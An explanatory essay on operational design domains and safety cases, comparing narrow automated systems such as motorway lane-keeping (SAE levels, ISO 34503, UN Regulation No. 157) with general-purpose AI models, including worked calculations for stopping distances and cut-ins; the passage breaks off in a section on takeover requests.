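# Operational design domains and safety cases: narrow automated systems compared with general-purpose AI

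## Narrow functions, general-purpose models and what it means to call either safe

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate. For a car, these include road type, speed range and weather. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For an automated system, the ODD defines that setting. Engineers developed both methods for machines with one job, and researchers are now trying to apply them to general-purpose AI models.

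A car that keeps its lane on a motorway steers between the painted lines and holds a distance from the vehicle ahead, and its maker can state that purpose in a sentence. By contrast, the developer of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could not list in advance everything people will try with it. People ask it questions, get it to write code and let it operate software on their behalf.

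### What "narrow" describes

Makers build and assure a narrow system for one stated function. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and has no fixed set of uses when it is built. The word "narrow" describes a system's function, not its technique. A lane-keeping system may well detect lane markings with a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from example data, and large language models are neural networks too.

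Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Their examples of purpose-specific models include a neural network that identifies pedestrians and a program that learns to recommend medical treatments. They count a model as general-purpose if its developers made it without explicitly considering the final system that would contain it. The distinction therefore depends on what the developers had in mind, and nobody could determine that by inspecting the software alone. A model's category can also change. Habli and colleagues note that researchers are already working on putting language models, and related models that take in images, into self-driving vehicles. If engineers fit a general-purpose model to one stated job and assure it for that job, it becomes a component of a narrow system.

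Having a narrow function is different from operating only in narrow conditions. A car that could drive itself on every road in the country, in any weather a competent human could manage, would have almost no limits on its operating conditions, but its function would still be narrow because it only drives.

### Who is driving

SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels according to who performs the driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it. The current scheme is in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. At Level 0 a human does the whole task. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 5 it drives wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could. Responsibility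 for the task moves from the human to the system between Levels 2 and 4.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | When the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises throughout | The driver takes over at once, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within its ODD | May stop supervising, but stays ready to take over | The system asks the human to take over, and the human responds |
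| 4 | Performs the whole driving task within its ODD, and deals with its own failures and limits | Travels as a passenger | The system brings the car to a low-risk state by itself |

Lane-keeping features can fall at several levels in this scheme. A feature that only nudges the car back when it drifts towards the line doesn't count as automation, because it acts momentarily and doesn't change the driver's role. A feature that continuously steers and controls speed while the driver supervises is at Level 2, a form of driver assistance. One that does the same without supervision is an automated driving system (ADS), SAE's term for any system at Levels 3 to 5. UN Regulation No. 157 governs one such system for motorways, the automated lane keeping system (ALKS).

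The levels differ in who has to deal with a fault. SAE International gives the example of a defective brake that pulls the car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2 the driver notices, and either corrects the steering or switches the feature off. At Level 4 the system detects the deviation, corrects it and keeps driving until it can reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder with the hazard lamps on. At Level 3 the human may look away from the road but has to respond to a request to take over, which UN regulations call a transition demand, and to any failure that an alert person in the seat would feel, such as a tyre blowing out. SAE does not expect the same person to notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror, because that failure is not apparent from the seat and does not affect the system's driving.

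*A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) points out that one ISO report calls the move into a minimal risk condition a "minimal risk manoeuvre", while J3016 includes it under "fallback". "Minimal risk manoeuvre" is the clearer name for what the car does by itself when it cannot continue and nobody takes over.

SAE's roles are technical and do not settle legal liability, but regulators have adopted the same boundary between driver assistance and an ADS. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries share. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance at Level 2 and holds the driver responsible at all times. Only an ADS may permit the driver to disengage, on the ground that only an ADS can manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD.

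A level is also a statement of the manufacturer's intent. SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish a feature's level, and that a higher number does not make a feature better. Under this scheme, a driver who has fallen asleep at Level 3 is still the person who must take over. Regulators have long worried that tired drivers may not perform the role assigned to them. The U.S. Department of Transportation warned in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) that drivers may not understand how much depends on their supervision. UNECE adds that the problem grows as the product improves, since drivers who see a system work well tend to supervise it less. Driver-monitoring equipment can check a driver's hands and eyes, but it cannot yet directly check whether the driver is paying attention.

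### Hazard, risk and failure

If spray hides the painted line on a motorway bend in heavy rain, a lane-keeping system may let the car drift out of its lane. The drift is a hazard, which is a condition that can lead to harm, and harm is the injury or damage itself. The same drift would harm nobody on an empty road but could kill someone if a lorry were alongside.

*Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety* (Tellis, Engelman and colleagues, 2016) uses a more formal version of the same idea. It defines a hazard as a state of the system that may lead to a loss when it coincides with a worst-case set of outside disturbances. The project behind it brought together six carmakers and was sponsored by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables* (Tellis) lists the four hazards the project analysed: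 the vehicle leaves the roadway, loses traction or stability, comes too close to threatening objects, or violates traffic laws and norms. The project defines these hazards as the same at every level of automation, but who has to prevent them depends on the level.

A failure, by contrast, occurs when a part or a system stops doing what its designers specified, as when a camera goes dead. When the car drifted in the rain, the camera and the software may both have performed exactly to specification, but the specification did not allow for so much spray. An engineer who looks only for broken parts will miss hazards of this sort. They are important for language models, which can produce false but plausible statements while every component runs as its developers built it.

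Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Some invented figures show how. Let the car drift out of its lane once in a million hours of use, and let one drift in twenty end in a crash that injures someone. The risk of injury is then

1/1,000,000 × 1/20 = 1 injury in 20 million hours.

The "one in twenty" depends partly on what UNECE calls controllability, a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided once the hazardous condition has occurred. An alert driver who catches the wheel lowers the "one in twenty", and so does a wide hard shoulder. If the maker adds a second sensor that makes drifts ten times rarer, and nothing else changes, the injury rate falls to one in 200 million hours, which is the residual risk. A full assessment would also separate bruises from deaths, which this calculation does not.

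A moving car always carries some residual risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Vehicle regulators express the limit as "unreasonable risk", which leaves room for argument about how much risk is too much. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA can recall vehicles that pose an unreasonable risk to safety even where no specific standard applies to them.

### The same system in another setting

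UNECE's rules on driver assistance define a highway as a road that is closed to pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. Both conditions reduce the risk independently of the lane-keeping system. A system that is poor at recognising pedestrians will seldom meet one on such a road, and a car that drifts towards the middle will hit a barrier before it reaches oncoming traffic.

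The same car, with the same software, loses both protections in a town centre. Children step out between parked vehicles, cyclists come up on the inside, and the lane markings stop at junctions. The car has not developed a fault, but there are more hazards and each is more likely to cause an injury. A claim that the lane-keeper is safe is therefore incomplete unless it names the road. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56, which Habli and colleagues quote, ties the claim in a safety case to a particular use of the system and the surroundings in which people will operate it.

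The setting also determines how capable a system has to be. SAE International observes that driverless airport shuttles and people movers have operated at Level 4 for decades. They follow a fixed course behind physical barriers, which keep out most hazards. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has to be far more capable, despite its lower level.

An ODD specifies the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. The conditions a car actually meets make up its operational domain, and these may fall outside the ODD, as when a driver switches on motorway assistance on a country lane. SAE describes Level 3 and 4 features as designed to prevent their own operation outside the ODD. For Level 2 features, the U.S. Department of Transportation accepted that manufacturers might be unable to restrict a feature fully to its intended conditions, and asked them to monitor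 and limit its use by whatever means they had.

A language model's setting varies much more. An invented drug dose is harmless in a short story but could kill a patient if it reached a prescription. Habli and colleagues distinguish upstream safety, which is work on a model apart from any particular deployment, from downstream safety, which is work on a system in its context of use. Safety cases for the most capable models have so far been mostly upstream. Their writers ask, for example, whether a model could help a malicious user make a biological weapon and whether its developers can control it. It makes sense to start there because, when almost anyone can use a model, a sufficiently dangerous capability is a hazard in nearly every setting. But an argument about bioweapons doesn't address the risk of an invented dose in a prescription, and Habli and colleagues are right to want both kinds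 of work in one safety case. The operating domain of such a model is harder to state than a car's.

### Where the two methods came from

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) is about ten years old. When SAE International first issued J3016, in January 2014, it used the phrase "driving modes", which it later rejected because it leaves out many of the relevant conditions. The NHTSA-sponsored carmakers' project had begun two months earlier. In June 2015 Christensen, Cunningham and colleagues (2015) still used "scope of operation" in *Key Considerations in the Development of Driving Automation Systems*. By March 2016 Tellis and colleagues had included the modern term in their glossary, giving geography, weather, time of day and road type as examples of the conditions it covers. That September the U.S. Department of Transportation issued voluntary guidance asking manufacturers to define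 and document an ODD for each highly automated system on their vehicles. The Department later replaced this guidance with *A Vision for Safety*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) now has a standard for writing ODDs, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), and lists organisations that develop safety cases among its intended users.

Safety cases are much older. Habli and colleagues trace them to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators were moving from checking compliance with detailed rules to setting goals and letting operators show how they had met them. They reasoned that the people who build and run a plant are best placed to work out how to make it safe, and that detailed rules fall behind in a fast-changing industry. Britain's offshore oil and gas industry adopted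 safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and its railways did so after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988.

The best-known warning about safety cases came from military aviation, where a review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to how a safety case can decay into paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries have adopted them because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. They may still work, but sixty years of use is a weaker argument for extending them to AI than it might appear.

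### "Should" and "will"

Comparing narrow systems with general-purpose AI raises a question of preference and a question of prediction. The first is whether companies and governments should favour narrow, reliable systems. Answering it requires knowing how often each kind of system causes harm when doing comparable work, how convincingly its makers can show this before they deploy it, and what people would lose without the more flexible system. It also requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which no measurement can provide.

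Forecasting whether narrow systems will dominate deployment requires evidence about costs, sales, patterns of use, investment and regulation. A system may sell poorly despite an excellent safety case or reach millions of buyers without one. A narrow ODD may not reflect the limits of the technology, since SAE International notes that manufacturers sometimes restrict a feature for reasons of revenue or risk management. Even if narrow products dominated the market, that would not show that narrowness had made them safe, nor would a good safety record show that buyers will keep choosing them.

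## How an operational design domain is specified

Engineers who write an ODD choose the attributes of the road and its surroundings that matter to the system, such as rain or lane markings, and decide which values of each to permit. They then state how the attributes depend on one another and which conditions lie outside the domain altogether. They must also define how to measure each attribute, so that the car and testers can check whether it is within its limits.

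Under ISO 34503, the ISO standard for specifying an ODD, the ODD may grow or shrink during development. Organisations other than manufacturers can also write ODDs. For example, a city council that wants to buy a driverless shuttle service can include one in its specification, and the developer should then compare its own ODD with the council's requirements before deployment.

### Choosing the attributes

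ISO sorts attributes into scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery means anything with a fixed position, even if its state changes, so traffic lights and movable bridges count. Environmental conditions include weather, light and the car's data connections. The dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself.

Each class divides into narrower ones. Scenery, for example, includes the drivable area, which includes the lane, whose markings may be clear, blurred, temporary or missing. Writers can stop at any level of detail, but a broad entry includes everything below it, so an ODD that permits "rainfall" without further detail also permits a cloudburst. If a system can handle only light rain, its maker has to state the limit in the ODD. ISO's example sets that limit at 2.5 mm an hour.

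Khastgir (2020) had already set out the same three classes for BSI, the UK's national standards body, in PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. ISO drew on it, and BSI then rewrote PAS 1883 as a guide to the ISO standard. The new edition, BSI's *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025), drops what ISO had superseded, explains the grammar of an ODD at greater length, gives more examples, and adds attributes for the type of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The scope of the consultation draft, BSI's *Operational design domain*, listed detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time.

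Rain shows why writers need such guidance. It can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so a gauge that averages over a minute may record light rain while a car a few hundred metres away drives through much heavier rain. Khastgir therefore requires writers to state the period and area over which they measure intensity. Snowfall rates are even harder to define, so Khastgir grades snow by how far a person can see through it. In the entry on fog and dust, Khastgir concedes that visibility, as a measure of human sight, applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths, which excludes radar.

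### An ODD for motorway lane-keeping

The table gives an illustrative ODD for a lane-keeping ADS. The limits for rain and light follow Khastgir's classes, in which moderate rain goes up to 7.6 mm an hour and light below 1 lux counts as night. The other figures are invented, and no manufacturer or regulator has endorsed any of them for this purpose.

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded | How to measure it |
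|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway with a barrier between the two directions | All other roads, slip roads, toll plazas | Map and satellite position |
| Lane markings | Clear on both sides of the lane | Blurred, temporary or missing | Camera; contrast readings on the test track |
| Curvature | Bends with a radius of at least 500 m | Tighter bends | Map; rate of turn and speed |
| Speed | Up to 110 km/h | Above 110 km/h | Wheel-speed sensors |
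| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute at the car | Heavier rain; any snow | Rain sensor, calibrated against a gauge |
| Light | At least 1 lux | Darker than 1 lux | Light sensor |
| Traffic | Motor vehicles at any density, moving or stopped | Pedestrians, cyclists and animals on the carriageway | Camera and radar |
| Roadworks | None | Cones, lane closures, diversions | Camera; live traffic data |
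| **Conditional rule** | In rain above 0.2 mm/h, up to 80 km/h | Faster driving in rain | Rain and speed sensors read together |

A car travelling at 95 km/h in rain falling at 3 mm an hour satisfies the table's speed and rain rows but is outside the ODD because it breaks the conditional rule. ISO's example of such a rule limits speed to 70 km/h in dry conditions and 40 km/h in rain. Khastgir used the same numbers three years earlier, but in miles per hour. Khastgir warns that a checklist may miss such dependencies, which written sentences capture better, so the rule needs its own row in the table.

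The rule is also slightly wrong because it depends on falling rain, and a road stays wet after a shower. Once the rain stopped, the sensor would read zero and the permitted speed would return to 110 km/h while lorries were still throwing up enough spray to hide the painted line. A wet surface is a separate attribute in Khastgir's scheme, and a careful writer would also tie the lower speed to it.

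An ODD that excludes pedestrians records only that the makers did not design the system to keep driving normally around someone on foot. People may still be on the carriageway, for example when they break down on a motorway and get out of their cars. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur where a system is deployed, and it asks for a clear boundary and a way for the car to fall back when it crosses that boundary.

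The table omits fog, wind and tunnels. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) describes a "permissive" convention, under which an ODD allows every value of any attribute it omits. Under this convention, the lane-keeper may drive at 110 km/h in dense fog. A stricter convention would exclude whatever the writers left out, but they would then have to list many harmless conditions. ISO lets writers omit attributes that are irrelevant to the system, so a reader needs to know which convention they used.

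Small errors of wording can change a domain substantially. One of Khastgir's sample ODDs permits curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which is two millimetres. The limit was presumably meant to apply to curvature, the reciprocal of the radius, which would exclude bends with a radius under 500 m. Another sample, from a Capri Project trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, has a checklist that permits snow and standing water only at small depths, but its written version permits both without giving a depth.

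### The domain as a set

Mathematical notation removes some of this ambiguity. Shakeri starts with a list of attributes and the set of values each can take, D₁ for the first attribute, D₂ for the second, and so on. Every possible combination of values then belongs to the product

X = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

and the ODD is the part of X that satisfies the specification:

ODD = {x in X : every rule in the specification is true of x}.

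Shakeri's example is a system for motorways without pedestrians. If there are three road types, and pedestrians are either present or absent, X has six members and the ODD has one, the pair (motorway, no pedestrians). Once Shakeri adds a maximum speed, both sets become infinite because speed varies continuously, but three short rules still specify the ODD. Writing the ODD in symbols also requires settling details. Shakeri's English sentence allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, while the formula requires a speed below 60, so a car doing exactly 60 km/h is inside the ODD according to the sentence but outside it according to the formula.

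Shakeri leaves conditional rules to later work, although the grammar already has "and" and "not", which are enough to write the rule in the table:

not (rain above 0.2 mm/h and speed above 80 km/h).

Rules about duration are harder to check because they depend on more than the conditions at a single moment. ISO allows a boundary such as "up to two minutes of heavy rain".

Shakeri uses "operational domain" for the whole of X, but the term more often means the conditions a system actually meets, a smaller set, M. A car will meet any combination in M that is outside the ODD, although its makers did not design for it. They also designed and tested for any combinations in the ODD that are outside M, even though these never arise. At any moment the car is in one combination, which ISO calls the current operational domain, and run-time monitoring means checking whether that combination satisfies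 the specification.

ISO also defines a "target operational domain", the conditions in the place where somebody intends to deploy the system. ISO writes that the target domain will often contain the ODD, then a few sentences later that the ODD can generally be expected to contain the target domain. Neither has to contain the other. For example, a lane-keeper's ODD might include motorways in countries where nobody sells the car, while its target domain includes roadworks that the ODD excludes. Shakeri complains that loose terminology in this field causes misunderstandings between engineering teams, which seems fair. Shakeri also objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy", because ISO's hierarchy classifies conditions in the world, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever its makers change the sensors.

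### Counting combinations and weighting tests

Take an ODD with ten attributes and allow each of them only five values. The number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

A simulator that spent one minute on each combination would run for more than 18 years, and an eleventh attribute would raise that to 93 years. The full task is larger still, because speed and rain have far more than five values and a combination of conditions does not specify what anyone on the road does. ISO uses the word "scenario" only for a test that adds behaviour, such as a lorry cutting in, to a set of conditions. It asks testers to compare their scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it they have covered. It also asks them to include scenarios at the ODD's boundary and outside it, for example to check that the system does not switch on outside the ODD.

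Software testers have long had ways to reduce such numbers. In pairwise testing, they choose cases so that every value of one attribute occurs at least once with every value of every other. Ten attributes with five values each give 1,125 such pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. This is efficient for finding faults that two conditions trigger together, such as low light and blurred markings. But it cannot give a failure rate, because the tests don't reflect how often the conditions occur.

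Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that this omission matters much more for learned components than for conventional software. When conventional software fails a test, a programmer can find the fault and fix it. A neural network will always make some mistakes, and nobody can trace them to a line of code, so testers have to ask how often it is wrong. In Wiesbrock's example, a network that tells dogs from cats gets 85% of dogs and 95% of cats right. A tester who uses 100 dogs and 900 cats reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats reports 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a customer there would see an accuracy of 90.7%. Both testers could have got that figure by weighting their results by the German ratio.

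Testers of a lane-keeper could go wrong in the same way by running half their tests in rain. They could avoid this by sampling conditions in proportion to how often they occur, but then rare conditions would hardly appear. If one hour in 10,000 on the motorway combines low sun with a wet road, a random sample of 1,000 hours has about a 90% chance of missing that combination. Testers can instead run extra tests in rare conditions and give each of those tests less weight when they calculate the overall rate. To do that, they need to know how often each combination occurs.

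Wiesbrock's method supplies those probabilities. It starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things and conditions in the ODD and the relations between them, and attaches a probability distribution to it. This is usually done with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities of some conditions depend on others, but such networks quickly become unmanageable. If the clarity of lane markings depended on rain, light and road surface, each with five values, the modeller would have to fill in a 125-row table for that attribute alone. In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller supplies only the overall frequency of each value and simple functions that describe the dependencies, and algorithms then work out the complete network. Testers can use the result to draw representative tests, to decide when they have run enough tests for a given quality target, and to reweight existing results.

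The worked example is obstacle detection for automatic trains, whose surroundings are much more regular than a road. For a lane-keeper, weather records would show how often it rains on a motorway, but not how often it rains while the system is on. Drivers may well switch it off in bad weather, so even perfect weather records could give the wrong probabilities.

### Deriving the domain from data

Experts have specified the domain so far, but aviation researchers have tried to derive it from recorded data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the ODD concept to any AI-based system. Aircraft engineers already use a similar concept, the flight envelope, which describes the limits within which an aircraft can fly safely. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses a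 flight envelope to illustrate how categories of data within an ODD can help engineers set requirements for a learned model and choose the architecture around it.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, go further and compute the boundary. Their starting point is that experts can often give the range of each parameter but cannot say how the parameters constrain one another, particularly where weather is involved. They treat each recorded state of the aircraft as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and put a bell-shaped function over it that equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new state x, the functions give scores α₁(x), α₂(x) and so on, which combine as

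α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x)).

If two recorded points give a new state scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and the rest give it 0, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state belongs to the ODD if its total reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold from held-back records, so that no more than a chosen share of valid states should fall outside the ODD. If engineers know that a state is outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby functions until that state scores below a fixed maximum.

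Christensen and colleagues tested the method on early versions of a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Its vertical component had 622,110 recorded points and its horizontal component had 385,925. The ODD of each component was already known, so the researchers could compare it with the computed one on a million sample states. More than 99% of the states that the computed ODD included were inside the known one. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid recorded states, the computed ODD included only 59% of the valid sample states for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the known ODD.

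The method did much better than the convex hull, a cruder alternative that uses the tightest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical data, the hull included 55% of the test points from that region. The new method included 4%, and about 0.5% when it was also given examples from the region marked as out of bounds.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a computed ODD shows where the data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. If the recordings for a lane-keeper came from a fleet whose drivers habitually drove at 110 km/h in heavy rain, the method would include those conditions in the domain. Experts would still have to mark them as out of bounds. The researchers present their method as a support for expert judgement and one piece of evidence in a larger safety case.

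### Features that nobody wrote down

Rain, light and curvature are categories that people find useful. A neural network receives a camera image as an array of numbers and may distinguish between images in ways that match none of these categories. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that engineers who rely too heavily on a human-centred domain to plan tests will therefore miss safety problems and gain false confidence.

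Ryan and McDermid first explain why the approach works for conventional machines. Engineers can build a physical part for a range of temperatures, a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves that range, and a human operator understands the surroundings in roughly the same way as the designers. They argue that none of this is true of a learned component. They show street art on the side of a building that an image-recognition network labelled as a bus. The street may have been dry, well lit and clearly marked, and so within any ODD an engineer would think to write. In the notation above, one combination x corresponds to an enormous number of different images, and a network may handle most of them well and a few badly.

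They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car failed to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and kept changing its classification of her. The crash supports their case less than the street art does, because an engineer could easily have listed people pushing bicycles in a human-readable domain and tested for them.

Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers use the human-written domain to design the component and then examine the trained model to find out where it works. For each gap between the two, engineers would first look for a safeguard elsewhere in the system, and would retrain the model only when the gap was dangerous and they had no better remedy. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is. Somebody would have to translate the model's internal representation into terms a safety engineer can use, and retraining might move the gaps.

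ISO allows writers to add attributes to an ODD, so an engineer could add "pictures of vehicles on buildings". This works only for features that somebody has noticed, and nobody would have listed street art before a network mistook some for a bus. The proposal to interrogate the model offers a way to find such features before they cause an accident, so that they can be added to the ODD.

Another answer is that engineers should never have expected the ODD alone to define which inputs a model can handle. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), though not written as a reply, distinguishes "in-ODD" inputs, which fit the defined input space, from "in-distribution" inputs, which also fit the function as the developers considered it during training. It makes the surrounding system responsible for passing on only inputs that meet both conditions. The distinction matters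 because, as *Setting AI in context* (2022) observes, developers often restrict a model's context implicitly when they select its training data. A car could in principle reject a strange image on a dry, sunny motorway. But the component that recognises strange images is often a neural network as well, and Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out of their work because each would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

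Statistical testing gives a better answer, at least for the overall failure rate. If testers sample real images from the roads where the system will operate, in the right proportions, street art will appear about as often as it does on those roads, and the measured failure rate will include the mistakes it causes. The testers don't need to know which features the network relies on. They lose this advantage if they generate images from a list of attributes, because the images won't include street art unless it is on the list. A sample of realistic size will also provide little information about very rare features. Data-derived domains are limited by a list too. Christensen and colleagues compute the boundary from parameters that engineers have already chosen to record, so the method can find unexpected relations between speed and altitude but not an attribute that is missing from the list.

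Drivers, regulators and councils will need a human-readable ODD however the network works internally. ISO requires an ODD that users can understand, so that they can take its limits into account. A driver can decide not to switch the system on in heavy rain, but could not act on a limit defined by a network's internal features. Ryan and McDermid keep the human-written domain as the starting point for design, so their objection is to how engineers use it in testing. That objection is a strong one, because a lane-keeper that passes tests in every permitted combination of rain, light and curvature may still fail on a particular stretch of dry, sunlit motorway, for a reason its ODD does not include.

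## Staying inside the domain and leaving it safely: lane-keeping as the worked example

A written ODD protects people only if the car can check while driving that its conditions still hold, and can stop safely when they don't. For motorway lane-keeping, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets numerical requirements for both. A carmaker must show inspectors that its automated lane keeping system (ALKS) meets the regulation before it can get approval.

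The original text capped speed at 60 km/h, which in practice confined the system to heavy traffic. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), in force since January 2023, raised the cap to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. Without that ability, a car whose driver did not take over at 130 km/h would have to stop in a lane of fast traffic.

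### Switching on and keeping watch

When a driver on a motorway presses the button to start the lane-keeping system, it may start only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. The system must have detected no fault in itself, and its data recorder must be working. The road must prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If any of these conditions is no longer met during the journey, the system normally has to issue a transition demand to the driver.

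The regulators specified the type of road but left weather limits largely to the manufacturer. The regulation requires only that conditions "allow the operation", so the manufacturer would have to set a limit such as the 7.6 mm of rain an hour in the illustrative ODD. Inspectors then assess how the system detects and compensates for weather that shortens the range of its sensors.

The system also has to keep checking that range. The regulation gives the example of checking that the car has, since starting, detected at least one object as far away as the range its maker declared. This would reveal a camera that had slipped out of alignment overnight, but the system needs a separate weather check to catch spray that begins ten minutes later.

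The system also monitors the driver. It must detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. It also issues one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. The driver may therefore look away from the road but may not sleep.

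Most of these checks give a yes-or-no answer, but a neural network tends to become less reliable gradually as the light fades or the rain gets heavier. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a graded check for a car that parks itself. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, trace the conditions that could lead to it, and combine these in a Bayesian network with measures of the quality of the detector and its training data. As the car moves, its sensors supply the current light, fog, rain and speed, and the network estimates how likely the detector is to be working correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. A lane-keeping system could use such an estimate to slow down before reaching a hard limit.

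Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also let an algorithm adjust the limits of the ODD using simulated drives, and some of the results look wrong. Interpreted in the units of their attribute table, one learned rule counts a fairly fast car in heavy rain as inside the ODD when visibility is below about 2,600 m, but outside it when visibility is better. The simulations may have included few such cases. A car that correctly enforced this rule would still hand back control in the wrong weather, so an engineer has to review learned limits before the car uses them.

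### Seeing far enough and keeping a gap

The system has to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, so the distance its sensors must reach depends on its speed. The United Nations sets a minimum of 46 m for a top speed of 60 km/h and 150 m for 130 km/h, based on braking at 5 m/s². A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), that is 130 m, which leaves 20 m, or a little over half a second, for the system to react. At 60 km/h, the car stops in 28 m, which leaves 18 m, or about 1.1 seconds.

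On a slippery road, a car may not be able to brake at 5 m/s², so the system has to lower its maximum speed to suit the available grip and visibility. This ODD limit changes during the journey, which makes it much more useful than a fixed one if the car can estimate grip correctly.

The gap to the vehicle in front follows a simpler formula, speed multiplied by a minimum time. At 60 km/h the time is 1.6 seconds, so a car must leave

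16.67 m/s × 1.6 s = 26.7 m.

For a bus or a lorry, the figures are 2.4 seconds and 40 m. Above 60 km/h, the system follows the rules of the country it is in. If the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, the system must avoid hitting it, unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap.

The regulation also covers pedestrians who should not be on the road. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. At higher speeds, it only needs strategies to reduce the risk of a collision, so someone who gets out of a broken-down car on a fast motorway has less protection.

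### When another car cuts in

A cut-in can remove the gap faster than the system can restore it, and some cut-ins are too close for any driver to avoid a collision. Under the regulation, time to collision determines which cut-ins the system must handle. When a slower car moves into the lane, the time to collision is d/v_rel, where d is the distance from the front of the ALKS car to the rear of the other car and v_rel is the difference between their speeds. This is the time until impact if neither car changes speed.

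From the slower car's point of view, the ALKS car approaches at v_rel and must lose all of that speed before it has covered d. Suppose its brakes take effect after 0.35 seconds and then slow it at 6 m/s². It covers 0.35 × v_rel during the delay and v_rel²/(2 × 6) while braking, so it avoids a collision if

d > 0.35 × v_rel + v_rel²/(2 × 6).

Dividing both sides by v_rel gives the rule in the regulation:

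time to collision > v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

If the ALKS car is closing at 20 km/h (5.56 m/s), the threshold is 0.46 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds, or 4.5 m. At 40 km/h, it is 0.93 + 0.35 = 1.28 seconds, or 14.2 m. Doubling the closing speed roughly triples the distance because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

This calculation starts when the outside of the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The system is required to avoid the collision only if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment. A car drifting across at 1 m/s moves 0.72 m in that time, so the movement had to be visible by the time its tyre was 0.42 m short of the marking. If a driver swerves across much faster or emerges from behind a lorry, the movement may not be visible for long enough.

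Braking at 6 m/s² is severe, since the regulation classes anything above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. A vehicle also cannot brake that hard on ice, but the formula has no term for the road surface.

In a tighter cut-in, the system can hit the other car without breaking the rule, but it must not switch off and leave the driver to handle the situation. It must reduce the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human could. That standard is sensible, but inspectors will find it harder to apply than the formula because they first have to agree on what such a human would have done. The regulation offers models of attentive drivers as guidance.

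### Ten seconds to take over

Later in the journey, the car approaches something outside the system's ODD. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the system has to issue the transition demand early enough that the car could still stop before reaching it. For unexpected events, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it issues the demand as soon as it detects them.

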